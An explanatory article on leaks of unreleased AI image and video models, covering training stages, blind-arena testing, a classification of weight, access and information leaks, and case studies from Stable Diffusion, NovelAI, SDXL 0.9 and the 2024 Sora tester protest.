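# Leaks of unreleased AI image and video models

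## What is a pre-release leak, and what can get out?

A pre-release leak is the exposure of an unreleased artificial intelligence model, or of information about it, to people its developer did not authorise. Many such leaks involve image and video models, which turn a written request, called a prompt, into a picture or a short clip. Since 2022, the public has encountered unreleased image and video models through copied files, access shared by testers, unfamiliar names in apps, and excellent models with no known maker on voting websites. People on social media tend to call all of these leaks, but they differ in what outsiders get and whether the developer can take it back. Some are not leaks, because the developer arranged them.

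### How a model is made

An image model typically learns by removing noise. Training software adds random speckle to a captioned picture and adjusts the model until it gets better at removing it. After enough repetitions, the model can gradually turn pure noise into a picture that fits a new caption. Video models do much the same with sequences of frames. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers saved as a file, store what it has learned. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

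Developers build a model in stages, and *Wan-Image* (2026) describes the ones Alibaba's Wan team used. The team first filtered its pictures, scoring each on more than 20 qualities, such as aesthetic appeal and the presence of a watermark. The main training run took 713,000 steps at low and medium resolution and covered 13.27 trillion tokens, the small pieces into which the system divides text and images. Another 223,000 steps used higher resolution, and 13,000 more used only carefully chosen examples. The team then tuned the model to human preferences and finally trained a version that runs more than eight times as fast. The tuning is needed because a model can be good at removing noise and still make pictures people do not like. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), on another Alibaba model, notes that the denoising objective does not directly capture composition, texture or faithfulness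 to the prompt.

Developers save the weights many times during training, as versions called checkpoints, and even the finished model may be a blend of several. The *Open Vision Banana* (2026) team trained its family of image models for 100,000 steps, then averaged the two to five checkpoints from the last 20,000 steps that did best on its benchmarks. So before launch there is often no single version that is "the model". A leaked file may be an early checkpoint and a poor guide to the product. Preference tuning alone improved the Wan model's score in head-to-head comparisons by 15 to 50 percent, depending on the task. The Wan product also includes one component that rewrites the user's prompt and another that sharpens the finished image, so a thief who took only the central image generator would get less than a paying customer does.

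### Download or hosting

A developer can publish a finished model's weights or keep them private. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places the options on a scale. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Next come models that people can use only through a particular app or website, such as Midjourney v7, and then models that other software can also use through an application programming interface (API). Further along are open-weight models, which anyone can download. A model that stays on its developer's servers is called a hosted model, and its users see the output but never hold the weights.

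*Motion Without State* (2026), a comparison of nine video models, shows the practical difference. The researchers ran six open-weight models on their own machines, where they could repeat every scene with three chosen random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise. They used the other three through the providers' APIs, where they sent one task at a time and could change only the settings each API allowed. A provider can also change the model at any time, block certain requests or switch the service off.

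None of this works once the weights have leaked. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the copies they host, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. Anyone who has the file can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

### The path to launch

A typical model starts as internal checkpoints, then goes to outside testers, perhaps to an anonymous public test, and then to a staged rollout and an announcement. Companies skip steps or run them in parallel, and each step gives more people the chance to expose something.

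While the model is internal, its weights sit on training servers and in cloud storage, where some staff and anyone who breaks in can reach them. Internal names spread through documents and code. Bengio and colleagues, writing about general-purpose AI, judge that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers, though they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Weights can also get out in other ways, and those of the image models Stable Diffusion and SDXL circulated before their general release.

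Outside testers can also leak a model. Before launching its video model Sora, OpenAI worked with red teamers, who try to make a system misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, red teamers in nine countries worked on successive versions of the product between September and December 2024 and tested more than 15,000 generations. Testers of a hosted model can share their access or their results, and a separate group of early users shared access to Sora that November. If a developer sends testers the weights, they can share the whole model.

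In an anonymous test, the developer lets the public try the model under a codename. Public use is intended, so the risk is that people find out who made the model.

A staged rollout gives the finished product to a few people first. OpenAI began with limited invitations for Sora 2, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. By this point a developer is also preparing apps, price lists, help pages and API entries, any of which may go live too early and reveal the new model's name. The stages can overlap. Shortly before OpenAI announced gpt-image-2, the model was already on leaderboards and available to selected ChatGPT testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 thinks before it generates*. The announcement ends the pre-release period, although somebody could still steal the secret weights of a hosted model.

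### How a blind arena works

Most anonymous tests take place in a blind arena, a website where people compare the outputs of two unnamed models. The best-known is Arena, which began as Chatbot Arena, a comparison site for text models. In the version that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote for either one, call a tie or reject both, and learns the models' names only afterwards. Image and video comparisons work the same way. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking.

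Hiding models' names keeps voters from rewarding a famous company. It also makes cheating harder, since someone who knows which model made each output can vote a favourite up the leaderboard. In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) call anonymity vital to a fair result for both reasons.

To turn votes into a ranking, arenas use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that chess federations use as well. It gives each model a strength, written ζ (zeta). *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) states the chance that voters prefer model B to model A as

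$$P(B \text{ beats } A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\zeta_A - \zeta_B}}$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time. If one model's strength exceeds the other's by 1, it should win about 73 percent of the votes between them, and if by 2, about 88 percent. The site's software searches for the strengths that make the votes already cast most probable. Two models that have never met can still be ranked against each other, because both have faced some of the same opponents. An unknown model needs only enough battles against known ones to get a reliable position.

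Arenas vary in who votes and on what. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, writes its own prompts. According to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, it shuffles which output appears on the left and sets one reference model, FLUX.2 dev, at a score of 1,000. For video, it counts only votes from evaluators it has screened, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Roughly one matchup in five is a check with a known answer, and the company discards all votes from a session that fails. The public can also vote on videos, but those votes don't affect the ranking. The company benchmarks some services before they are publicly available, so its arena may also include unreleased models.

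Developers have tested unreleased models in arenas for years. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, published rules for this testing in March 2024. Developers received their model's rating and a sample of up to 20 percent of the votes. Under the current procedure, described in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model counts as unreleased if its weights are not open and no public API or service offers it. Arena gives the model its own label, collects at least 1,000 votes, sends the results privately to the developer and takes the model down. The developer may withdraw it sooner and may enter several variants at once. Every battle includes at least one public model. When Arena opened its video battles on the web, it told visitors that they might encounter the next big model under a codename.

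### Three kinds of leak

The most useful way to sort leaks is by what outsiders obtain. In a weight leak, they obtain the model's weights. In an access leak, they can use an unreleased hosted model without permission but do not obtain its weights. In an information leak, they obtain only a name, a document, some interface text or a sample output, and cannot use the model.

| Kind | What outsiders gain | Can the developer reverse it? | What would prove it |
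|---|---|---|---|
| Weight leak | The model itself, to run, copy and alter | No; private copies survive any takedown | A working file that matches weights the developer later publishes, or the developer's confirmation |
| Access leak | Use of the model while the opening lasts | Largely; the developer can cancel access, but outputs already saved stay out | Several people independently getting results from the developer's own servers, or the developer's confirmation |
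| Information leak | Knowledge that a model exists, and perhaps what it can do | No; deleting the page does not erase what people saw | An archived page or app file that others can inspect, or the developer's confirmation |

Weight leaks are the easiest to verify, because anyone with the file can test it, and an exact match with a later official release leaves little doubt. Access leaks are harder to verify once the developer has closed the opening, because the remaining evidence is mostly screenshots and saved outputs, and a picture alone does not show which system made it. Information leaks provide the weakest evidence. A model name in an app's text shows only that somebody typed it, not that a working model exists, let alone that the company will release one.

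A single event can also fall into two categories. If someone with unauthorised access to a hosted model posts pictures made with it, the event is an access leak for that person but an information leak for people who see only the pictures, because they learn something about the model without being able to use it.

### Did the developer authorise it?

A pre-release leak is an exposure that the developer did not authorise for the people it reached. An anonymous test is therefore not a leak. Arena's FAQ explains that its codenamed models come from developers it works with directly, so those developers intend visitors to use them. A limited preview, in which a developer openly gives a chosen group early access, is not a leak for that group either. Arena has a public variant of the preview. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a developer could offer a named model on the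 site and have its score published before general release if it publicly promised to release the same model within two weeks.

The words "to these people" matter most with testers. A company that invites 300 artists to try a model has authorised only those 300. If one of them posts a login on a public website, everyone who then uses it is taking part in an access leak, even if the artist obtained it legitimately. Whether sharing sample pictures counts as a leak depends on the terms of the invitation, since some previews encourage testers to share their work and others forbid it.

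Attribution, which means working out which model produced a given output, is different from leaking. If observers study a codenamed model and correctly guess its maker, nothing has leaked, because they relied on what the developer chose to show them, even if the guess annoys the developer. An invented rumour is not a leak either, because nothing was exposed. Somebody made up a name or a release date, or passed off another system's picture as the new model's. Many claims cannot be identified as leaks, guesses or inventions, and an unverified claim should be treated as a rumour until evidence turns up.

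Outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer meant the public to find out, which makes intent hard to use as a test for a leak. For example, an unfamiliar model name might appear in a public API's list for an hour and then vanish. An engineer may have published it by mistake, or the marketing department may have wanted to prompt speculation, and the list would look the same in either case. Later statements do not settle the matter, because a company has reason to call a planned tease an accident and may prefer to present a mistake as planned. Intent can also differ within a company, since one team may approve a disclosure that another would have stopped.

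A codenamed model's disappearance from an arena is particularly poor evidence of a mistake. Under Arena's procedure, every anonymous test ends with the model's removal. The results go privately to the developer, so there may be no public explanation, and observers may take the removal for a hurried withdrawal.

Authorisation is not always visible either, but it leaves more evidence than intent does. Arenas publish their rules, invitations have terms, and companies that cut off access sometimes say why. Without such evidence, an observer can still describe what became visible and to whom, but should leave open whether it was a leak.

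## What happened when image model weights leaked?

Four episodes from 2022 and 2023 show how image models' weights have got out. All involve Stable Diffusion, which the British company Stability AI funded and promoted, or models built on it or named after it. Stability meant to publish the weights of Stable Diffusion and SDXL soon anyway, but NovelAI's owner meant to keep its model private. Stable Diffusion 1.5 may not have leaked, because one of the companies behind it published it openly.

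| Model and date | Who held the weights | How they got out | Time before the planned release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Its developers and approved researchers | A copy appeared on the message board 4chan | About five days | Confirmed weight leak |
| NovelAI's image model, October 2022 | NovelAI's owner, Anlatan | Someone took them from the company's systems | No release date; Anlatan kept the weights private | Confirmed weight leak |
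| Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022 | Runway and Stability | Runway published them | Stability had given no date | Disputed release |
| SDXL 0.9, July 2023 | Stability, approved researchers and some testers | Copies appeared on torrent sites | Apparently nine days or more | Reported weight leak |

### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stable Diffusion grew out of research by the CompVis group at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich and by Patrick Esser of the AI video company Runway. Stability AI supplied the computing power. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (Smith, 2025), a High Court judgment on a copyright and trade mark claim, the judge reconstructed the model's history from emails and chat messages. In a chat on 26 July 2022, a member of LAION, the non-profit that assembled the training data, asked why the group should not release another version immediately. Emad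 Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, replied that he did not trust "model checkpoint proliferation ahead of launch", but that it would be fine after the launch.

In the first of two launch stages, on 10 August, Stability opened the model to researchers. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, anyone could read the code, but only people who had been given access could download the weights from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day. The model needed less than 10 GB of memory on an ordinary graphics card, so anyone who obtained the weights could run it at home.

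A copy soon reached 4chan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives the date as 17 August, five days before the public release. The file may have arrived a little earlier, because the entry relies on a single news report and concerns what 4chan users did with the model, which included making celebrity deepfakes. Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say* (2022) quotes that report, a TechCrunch article of 24 August in which Mostaque called the leak "unfortunate". In a question session that October, transcribed in Bryce Drennan's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, Mostaque confirmed to users that the weights leaked when Stability released them to academics, but he did not say who had posted the file.

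Stability went ahead with the public release on 22 August, using version 1.4 of the model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes this version as having "a few extra training steps" compared with version 1.3, which researchers had received. The 4chan copy was therefore probably version 1.3. The official release also came with a licence that restricted harmful uses and a safety classifier, a separate program that checks finished images and blocks unwanted ones. Users could switch the classifier off, so the official weights were almost as easy to misuse as the leaked ones.

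Stability lost a few days of control over who had the model and on what terms. By mid-October, the company had counted more than 200,000 downloads of the open version. An early copy had little lasting value once anyone could legally download a better one.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a commercial service from Anlatan, a US company formed in June 2021. Its engineers had adapted and improved Stable Diffusion. Mostaque told users that NovelAI's version accepted prompts about three times as long as the original's, handled a wider range of picture sizes and drew better hands. Anlatan kept its weights private, so the leak gave away a model the company had never meant to release.

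In an early account of the theft in Drennan's transcript, Mostaque said that someone had stolen code from NovelAI's system about a week before the company was due to publish its improvements. NovelAI had since released a list of them. Publishing the methods made sense at that point because anyone with the stolen code could already study them, but it did not give anyone permission to use the model.

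In one of its copyright notices, addressed to the code-hosting site GitHub and dated 30 November, Anlatan (2022) said that a user had distributed its model and development code, and that the original code was in a private repository which this user had no right to enter. The signatory swore to the notice's accuracy under penalty of perjury. The notice confirms that the leak was real and unauthorised, but it does not explain how the intruder got in. The user named in the complaint need not have been the thief, since by then anyone could have picked up the files.

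The notices relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets a copyright owner tell a website where an infringing copy is. The website normally removes the copy promptly. If the person who posted it objects, the website restores it unless the owner goes to court. Before removing anything, GitHub contacts the people responsible for some or all of the projects, gives them a chance to make changes and tells them how to contest the claim.

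Anlatan made slow progress in getting leaked NovelAI checkpoints taken down. On 12 November it sent Google two complaints alleging that people were using notebooks on Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser, to distribute them. A Hugging Face user later pasted the text of both complaints into a discussion thread titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("anything-v3.0: suspected DMCA copyright infringement"). In one complaint, Anlatan explained that Google's form would not accept a Colab address, and it supplied a Google Drive address instead.

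The GitHub notice covered one project and 23 forks, which are other users' copies of it. GitHub treats each fork as separate, so Anlatan had to find and list every one. The main project and seven of the forks had "ImageAI" in their names, while the other 16 had "NovelAI", which suggests the owner had renamed the project after people began copying it. The names also included "lowvram", meaning a version for graphics cards with little memory, so hobbyists were adapting the leaked model to cheaper hardware as well as sharing it. According to Anlatan, this was the second time it had caught the same user.

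GitHub mostly hosted code copied from Anlatan's servers and an introductory page that linked to downloads elsewhere, rather than the model itself. Taking down the page removed the links but left the files they pointed to. Anlatan would have had to send separate notices to whoever stored those files. A torrent has no central store, because the people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another.

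No web search could have found the copies on people's own computers. Someone who downloaded NovelAI's model in October could still run it in December, or upload it again under a new name, regardless of what GitHub and Google had removed by then.

Takedowns still deterred some casual users and warned businesses that using the model carried legal risk. Stability added some pressure when Mostaque said that it would not support stolen code or leaked models, partly because users could face "very dangerous liability concerns". He had also approved banning a developer known as Automatic, who had made a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, from Stability's chat server, and he linked the ban to that policy. But Mostaque acknowledged that NovelAI had itself copied some openly licensed code before withdrawing it and apologising. He also pointed out that the banned developer's software was still available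 to anyone on GitHub.

### How merging hides a model's origin

A leaked model can also survive as an ingredient of other models. One way is fine-tuning, in which somebody continues training the leaked weights on new pictures. Another is merging, which needs no training at all. Merging software takes two models with the same internal layout and averages them, one weight at a time:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = (1-\alpha)\,W_A + \alpha\,W_B$$

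Here W_A and W_B are the weights of the two models, and α (alpha) is the share that comes from model B. Suppose a weight is 0.20 in model A and 0.60 in model B, and α is 0.25. The merged weight is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30, which matches neither original weight. The program repeats this for hundreds of millions of weights, which takes an ordinary computer a few minutes.

Averaging the weights of two unrelated models usually produces rubbish, because the weight at a given position does a different job in each. Averaging tends to work when both models descend from the same parent, which is why *Open Vision Banana* could average its checkpoints. Hobbyists could likewise mix NovelAI's model with others because they all came from Stable Diffusion. A second method subtracts the original Stable Diffusion weights from the leaked model's, which leaves roughly what NovelAI's training had added,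 and then adds the difference to another model.

The simplest way to recognise a leaked file is by its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Identical files have the same checksum, but changing a single weight produces a completely different one. Merging the leaked model with another changes nearly all of its weights, so a website that blocks the leaked file by its checksum will not block the merged version. The maker of the merged file decides what its name and description disclose.

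Someone with both parent models can still detect a simple merge. In the example, the merged weight has moved 0.10 away from model A, which is a quarter of the 0.40 that separates A from B. If every other weight has also moved a quarter of the way, the match can't be a coincidence. Detection gets harder when people merge the model again, use different proportions in different layers or fine-tune the result. An investigator then has to look for a fainter statistical resemblance, after subtracting the similarities shared by all models derived from Stable Diffusion. Anlatan has the original weights and could check whether another model contained them, but an outsider would need a copy of the leaked file to do so.

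Without such a comparison, users resorted to accusations. The thread containing Anlatan's complaints was about Anything v3, a community model. The person who started it said that the model's publisher had confessed to infringement. Other users called the posts spam and pointed out that Anlatan had sent no notice to the person running that page. The complaints do not settle the matter, because they concern notebooks that distributed NovelAI's own checkpoints and never mention Anything v3. The thread's title also refers to the "Hello Asuka" test, in which users tried to reproduce a known NovelAI picture.

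In *商用利用不可能 no commercial use*, another Hugging Face user, ryuuusyutumodelleaked, raised the same Anlatan complaints against a different community model, and the model's page owner closed the discussion. NovelAI's weights are quite plausibly still present in merged models, because merging is easy and people shared the files widely. But an accusation of this kind against any particular model remains unverified until someone compares the weights.

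### Stable Diffusion 1.5, October 2022

At the same October session, users asked Mostaque when Stability would release Stable Diffusion 1.5. He played it down as a modest improvement on 1.4 and gave no date. He said the developers wanted more time to consider dangerous uses, and that Anna Eshoo, a member of the US Congress, had called for restrictions on the technology. Stability was also moving the project from CompVis's control to its own, with lawyers checking each step, and he believed this process was "nearly complete".

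Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face later that month. Accounts often say that Stability then tried to have the model removed. The best evidence is a post in the public thread *Legal issue(s)*, where Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that Stability had asked for a takedown and called the model "a leak of their IP" (intellectual property). Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request. It did not know what agreements, if any, Runway and Stability had, so it marked the page as disputed and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly.

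Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied in the thread. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of research Runway had helped to create and publish. He said there had been no breach of intellectual property and thanked Stability for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability's lawyers then withdrew the request, and julien-c closed the discussion. Turing Post's *Runway Chronicles* gives the same sequence and describes the two companies as going from friends to foes.

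The request and its withdrawal are well documented. Whether this was a leak depends on who had the right to release the model, and that question had several possible answers.

The licence for versions 1.1 to 1.4 named the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors". Esser worked at Runway. Rombach had been at CompVis but joined Stability at some point that autumn, so the two named owners may by then have been working for opposite sides of the dispute. The licence for version 2.0, which came out in November and was trained from scratch, lists Stability as a copyright owner.

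Stability's claim rested at least partly on having paid for computing power. It could argue that whoever pays for a training run should control the result. Valenzuela countered by calling the contribution a "donation", since a donor does not normally own what the recipient makes. Only an agreement covering that computing power could show which company was right, and neither produced one in the thread.

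Some of Stability's own statements made its position awkward. Mostaque had just told users that nearly all of its developers had contracts allowing them to release any model they worked on as open source. "So legally, we can't stop them," he said. Those contracts would not have covered a Runway employee, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that only Stability could approve a release. In Stability's written testimony to a US Senate committee, Brooks (2023) said that the company "took over the exclusive development of Stable Diffusion" in 2022. Mostaque's remarks suggest that this handover was still unfinished in October, in which case Runway published version 1.5 while it was under way.

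The open licence lets anyone distribute modified versions of the model, but it does not by itself oblige people to share the versions they make, or give an intruder the right to copy one from a private server. Several people in the Hugging Face thread thought the licence resolved the whole dispute. One argued that nobody could steal version 1.5, because it continued the training of version 1.2, and that the same was true of NovelAI's model. The licence does help Runway, which had worked on the model and already had the weights.

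The High Court dealt with related questions three years later but did not decide these. Getty Images, a photo agency, wanted to hold Stability responsible for the release of versions 1.1 to 1.4. Smith, the judge, found that CompVis had published them on its own pages and that Stability's funding, publicity and links did not make it the publisher. She called version 1.5 "unofficial", but only in passing, because Getty had dropped that version from its case. Stability successfully denied having released the earlier versions through those pages, although in 2022 it had treated version 1.5 as its property.

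The two positions are compatible if Stability gained rights over later work that it did not have over the original. Its withdrawal of the takedown request does not rule this out, since Stability may have acted more because of bad publicity than for legal reasons. The release is best described as disputed. When several organisations build a model together, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release was authorised, because that depends on private contracts that the partners themselves may interpret differently.

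Version 1.5 also shows how little a publisher can do once the weights are public. Runway later removed its own page. The Hugging Face user ZXC172 then uploaded an archive copy and explained in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* that the original page had gone.

### SDXL 0.9, July 2023

Stability AI tried a research release again with its next major model, SDXL 0.9, which it announced in June 2023. The main model had 3.5 billion parameters, or individual weights, compared with roughly 890 million in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a second model added fine detail to its pictures. People could use SDXL 0.9 immediately on Stability's Clipdrop website, and API customers would get it on 26 June. Only researchers could get the weights, and they had to apply with an academic email address and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Stability planned to publish version 1.0 openly in mid-July.

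The leak let people run SDXL on their own computers, retrain it and use it without Stability's restrictions. It revealed little about what the model could draw, since the public could already try it.

Civitai (2023), a website where hobbyists share image models, kept a dated log of what happened, starting on 7 July, when it expected the general release on 18 July. Some testers and creators already had the weights, and copies had appeared on torrent sites, along with malicious files disguised as the model. Civitai had uploaded a copy to its own site but would not let anyone download it until Stability agreed. By 9 July, Stability was letting everyone download version 0.9 from Hugging Face. Two days later, users had to apply again, but Stability was accepting every application.

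Stability had in effect stopped choosing who could have the weights. Opening the official page still made sense, because people could get a genuine file there instead of risking a torrent, and applicants still had to accept the research licence. The timing suggests that Stability was responding to the leak, but Civitai found no official announcement of the change.

Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, eight days after the date in Civitai's log. There is little evidence that the leak caused the delay. Stability had described the mid-July date as unconfirmed when it announced version 0.9, and Civitai reported before the 18th that the company might release something between 0.9 and 1.0 on that day. Stability could also have delayed the release because the model needed more work.

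A leak of an unfinished version can cause trouble even when the final version is only weeks away. Hobbyists make add-ons for image models, such as small files that let a model draw a particular character or style. Many of these files store adjustments to the weights of the version they were trained on. If the developer changes the weights between versions 0.9 and 1.0, an add-on made for 0.9 may work badly or not at all with 1.0, and its maker has to retrain it or stay with the old version. A developer in Stability's position has good reason to worry that people will build many add-ons for the leaked model and be slow to leave it.

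### After 2023

It is unclear whether anyone leaked an image or video model's weights in 2025 or 2026. Bengio and colleagues reported no confirmed thefts, but they covered only general-purpose AI. The NovelAI case shows that a specialised image company can lose its weights without attracting the attention that a general-purpose AI developer would.

A theft from Suno, which makes a music generator, shows that hackers can still break into an AI company through an employee. According to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code* (2026), the hacker said they had infected an employee with a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and used it to get credentials for GitHub and cloud services. They took source code and, reportedly, a customer list. Suno confirmed the hack. The case involved a music company and source code rather than image or video model weights, but a company that keeps its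 weights in cloud accounts like these could lose them to the same attack.

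## How did testers open OpenAI's Sora to the public?

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists let anyone use Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video model, for about three hours. They used access that OpenAI had given some of them as testers. This was a confirmed leak of access to the model, but the weights stayed with OpenAI.

OpenAI had shown sample clips from Sora that February but withheld the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Sora was leaked in protest over allegations of 'art washing'* (2024) quotes the company's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, who said OpenAI still had to perfect the model, deal with risks such as impersonation and find more computing power. Artists tested it in the meantime, and OpenAI counted more than 500,000 requests in nine months from more than 300 early users in over 60 countries.

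One of the testers was Jake Elwes, a British artist who had worked with AI for nearly a decade. In October 2024, OpenAI invited Elwes to test Sora and, optionally, to enter a competition for films that would showcase it. On *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, a website about the protest, Elwes (2024) describes the programme as a call for advertisements. In a personal essay on the same site, Elwes recalls telling OpenAI that its engineers were moving ahead without always considering the effect on artists. Elwes did not submit a film and instead helped to open the model to everyone.

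### The three hours

A group calling itself PR Puppets put up a page on Hugging Face with a prompt box and an open letter. Word spread on X, where one user urged people to try the page before it was shut down. The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) first reported on the page while it was still working, though overloaded, and before OpenAI had commented. According to Elwes, visitors made 217 videos, or a little more than one a minute. Then the page stopped producing videos. According to a new line above the letter, OpenAI had temporarily shut down early access for all artists.

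The exact times are less certain. *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article stamped 5 p.m. US Eastern time that Tuesday, reported that OpenAI had already closed access. If the stamp applies to the whole article, the page must have opened by about 2 p.m. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers* puts the opening late on Tuesday and the closure on Wednesday morning. This is probably wrong, because The Decoder's update with OpenAI's reply is also dated Tuesday.

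OpenAI almost certainly ended the access, though Digital Trends was unsure whether OpenAI or Hugging Face had done so. OpenAI told Goldman that it had "temporarily paused user access while we look into this", and Hugging Face still listed the page as running about a month later.

### Why the weights stayed safe

The page was a Space, a small app hosted on Hugging Face. When a visitor typed a prompt, the app sent it to Sora's API with a tester's credential, a secret code that identifies an authorised user. OpenAI's servers accepted the credential, made the video and sent it back to the page. Any filters OpenAI applied to requests with that credential would also have applied to visitors' requests.

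According to The Decoder, AI developer Tibor Blaho examined the app's code and found that it connected directly to OpenAI's API with fixed login data. Elwes describes this as "indirect access" to the key, so visitors apparently used the key without seeing it. One X user suggested copying the page, but it didn't work when they tried it, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora Video Generator is Leaked Online by Angry Artists* (2024). If the key was stored in the page's private settings, a copy would have had the code but no way to log in.

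The file list for *PR-Puppet-Sora* shows that PR-Puppets published only three files, totalling about 18 kilobytes. By comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 has roughly 890 million weights, which would take up about 50,000 times as much space even at one byte each. The group's Hugging Face profile also listed no models. The code on the page ran the group's own interface, so Artnet's *Artists With Early Access to A.I. Tool Release Blistering Open Letter* was wrong to report that the artists had leaked Sora's code.

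OpenAI could end the leak by rejecting the page's credential, because the page could not generate videos without it. Anlatan could not do this when NovelAI's weights leaked. OpenAI also suspended access for all the artists, without explaining why. It may not have known at first whose credential the page was using, or it may have feared that another tester would open a second page. OpenAI could not recall the videos that people had already saved and posted.

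On the day of the leak, there was some reason to doubt it was genuine, because OpenAI would not confirm it to The Verge, as PetaPixel noted. The organisers' later account and the suspension leave little doubt now. Elwes insists that the protest "wasn't a hack or a leak". Nobody hacked anything, but the testers had no permission to share their access. Elwes practically concedes this on the protest website by asking why OpenAI's intellectual property should be off limits if artists' work is not.

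### Were the artists unpaid staff?

Elwes, Akten and colleagues made three main complaints in *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, the open letter on the page. They said hundreds of artists were testing Sora and giving feedback without pay for a company worth $150 billion, while only a few would have their films screened and receive a small reward. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before an artist could share it. Finally, they accused the company of "art washing", or using artists' involvement to persuade the world that Sora was a useful tool for artists.

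The group did not object to AI art itself, and its members pointed out that OpenAI probably would not have invited them if they had. They recommended open video models such as CogVideoX and Mochi 1, which artists could run without a company's approval, but admitted that many artists lacked the equipment or skills to do so.

OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to use Sora or provide feedback. It said hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on, and it promised further support through grants and events. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said the artists' only obligations were to use the tool responsibly and not share confidential details. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* adds that the company had funded some projects, including film festival screenings and exhibitions.

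The two sides largely agree that the artists' work was valuable. OpenAI later wrote that data from early users had improved the model's behaviour, and it used some of that data to test Sora's safeguards. Because artists said visible watermarks were a nuisance, the company also let paying customers download videos without them. This is product development, which supports both the complaint about unpaid work and OpenAI's claim that the artists had some influence.

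The main disagreement is over whether free access was a fair exchange. In Domus' *We tested Sora, the AI that creates videos with ChatGPT* (2024), one artist who tested Sora called the terms "more than fair", citing free use of an advanced tool, no duty to report bugs or promote the company, and trips at OpenAI's expense. The artist conceded that the competition prizes of around $1,500 were low, but nobody had to enter. The protesters had enjoyed the same benefits for months and left only weeks before the launch. Even so, the artist shared many of their views and wanted all generative AI to be open source.

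The same tester wrote that artists could publish what they made as long as they respected intellectual property rights, but according to the letter, OpenAI had to approve everything. The rules may have differed between testers or changed over time, or approval may have been a formality that some people barely noticed. The programme's written terms could settle the question, but neither the letter nor OpenAI's reply quotes them.

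Nobody knows how many testers supported the protest, according to C21Media's *Sora testers leak text-to-video platform in protest, accuse OpenAI of 'art washing'*. Gizmodo's *Artists Stick It to 'AI Overlords' and Leak OpenAI's Sora Video Generator* counted 16 authors of the letter. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* puts the group at around 20, and some signatories stayed anonymous. Another tester, André Allen Anjos, said that most artists in the programme did not share the protesters' views, which may well be true but is one participant's impression. Elwes acknowledges a backlash from other artists, who also lost access, at least temporarily, because of a protest they had not joined.

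In *Reply to Dear Corporate AI Overlords Letter*, Boucher (2024), a commentator on AI art, wondered why the protesters had signed up, since early access for artists is obviously a form of publicity. Boucher still wanted companies to pay artists who help build these tools. The two views are compatible, because people can knowingly accept a deal and later decide it was a bad one. Elwes says the discomfort grew as the programme went on.

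### What outsiders learned about Sora

The page gave people outside OpenAI's testing program their first chance to try Sora with their own prompts. Readers can check some of what people saw and guessed against *Sora is here* (2024), OpenAI's launch announcement from 13 days later.

| Detail | Basis on 26 November | What the launch showed |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of up to 10 seconds | Observed in the page's settings | The product allowed up to 20 seconds |
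| Resolution of up to 1080p | Observed in the page's settings | The product had the same maximum |
| A visible OpenAI watermark | Observed on clips that people shared | Watermarks were on by default |
| A faster "turbo" version | Inferred from the code | OpenAI released Sora Turbo |
| Abilities OpenAI had not yet shown | Inferred from the words "video gen" in the API | Nothing that confirms the guess |

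The page limited visitors to 10-second clips, but the finished product could make clips twice as long, so an interface is a poor guide to what a model can do. WebJosh's *OpenAI's text-to-video model Sora leaked by early testers*, citing TechCrunch, also mentions the watermark. This was weak evidence by itself, since anyone can add a logo to a video, but it was stronger alongside code that sent requests to OpenAI.

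Blaho based his turbo guess on the code, and it fitted earlier reports that OpenAI was preparing a faster version. Digital Trends reported that the February model had needed 10 minutes to make a one-minute clip. At launch, OpenAI described Sora Turbo as "significantly faster" than that model, which confirms that a turbo version existed. The leaked page very likely used the same version, though this is not proven.

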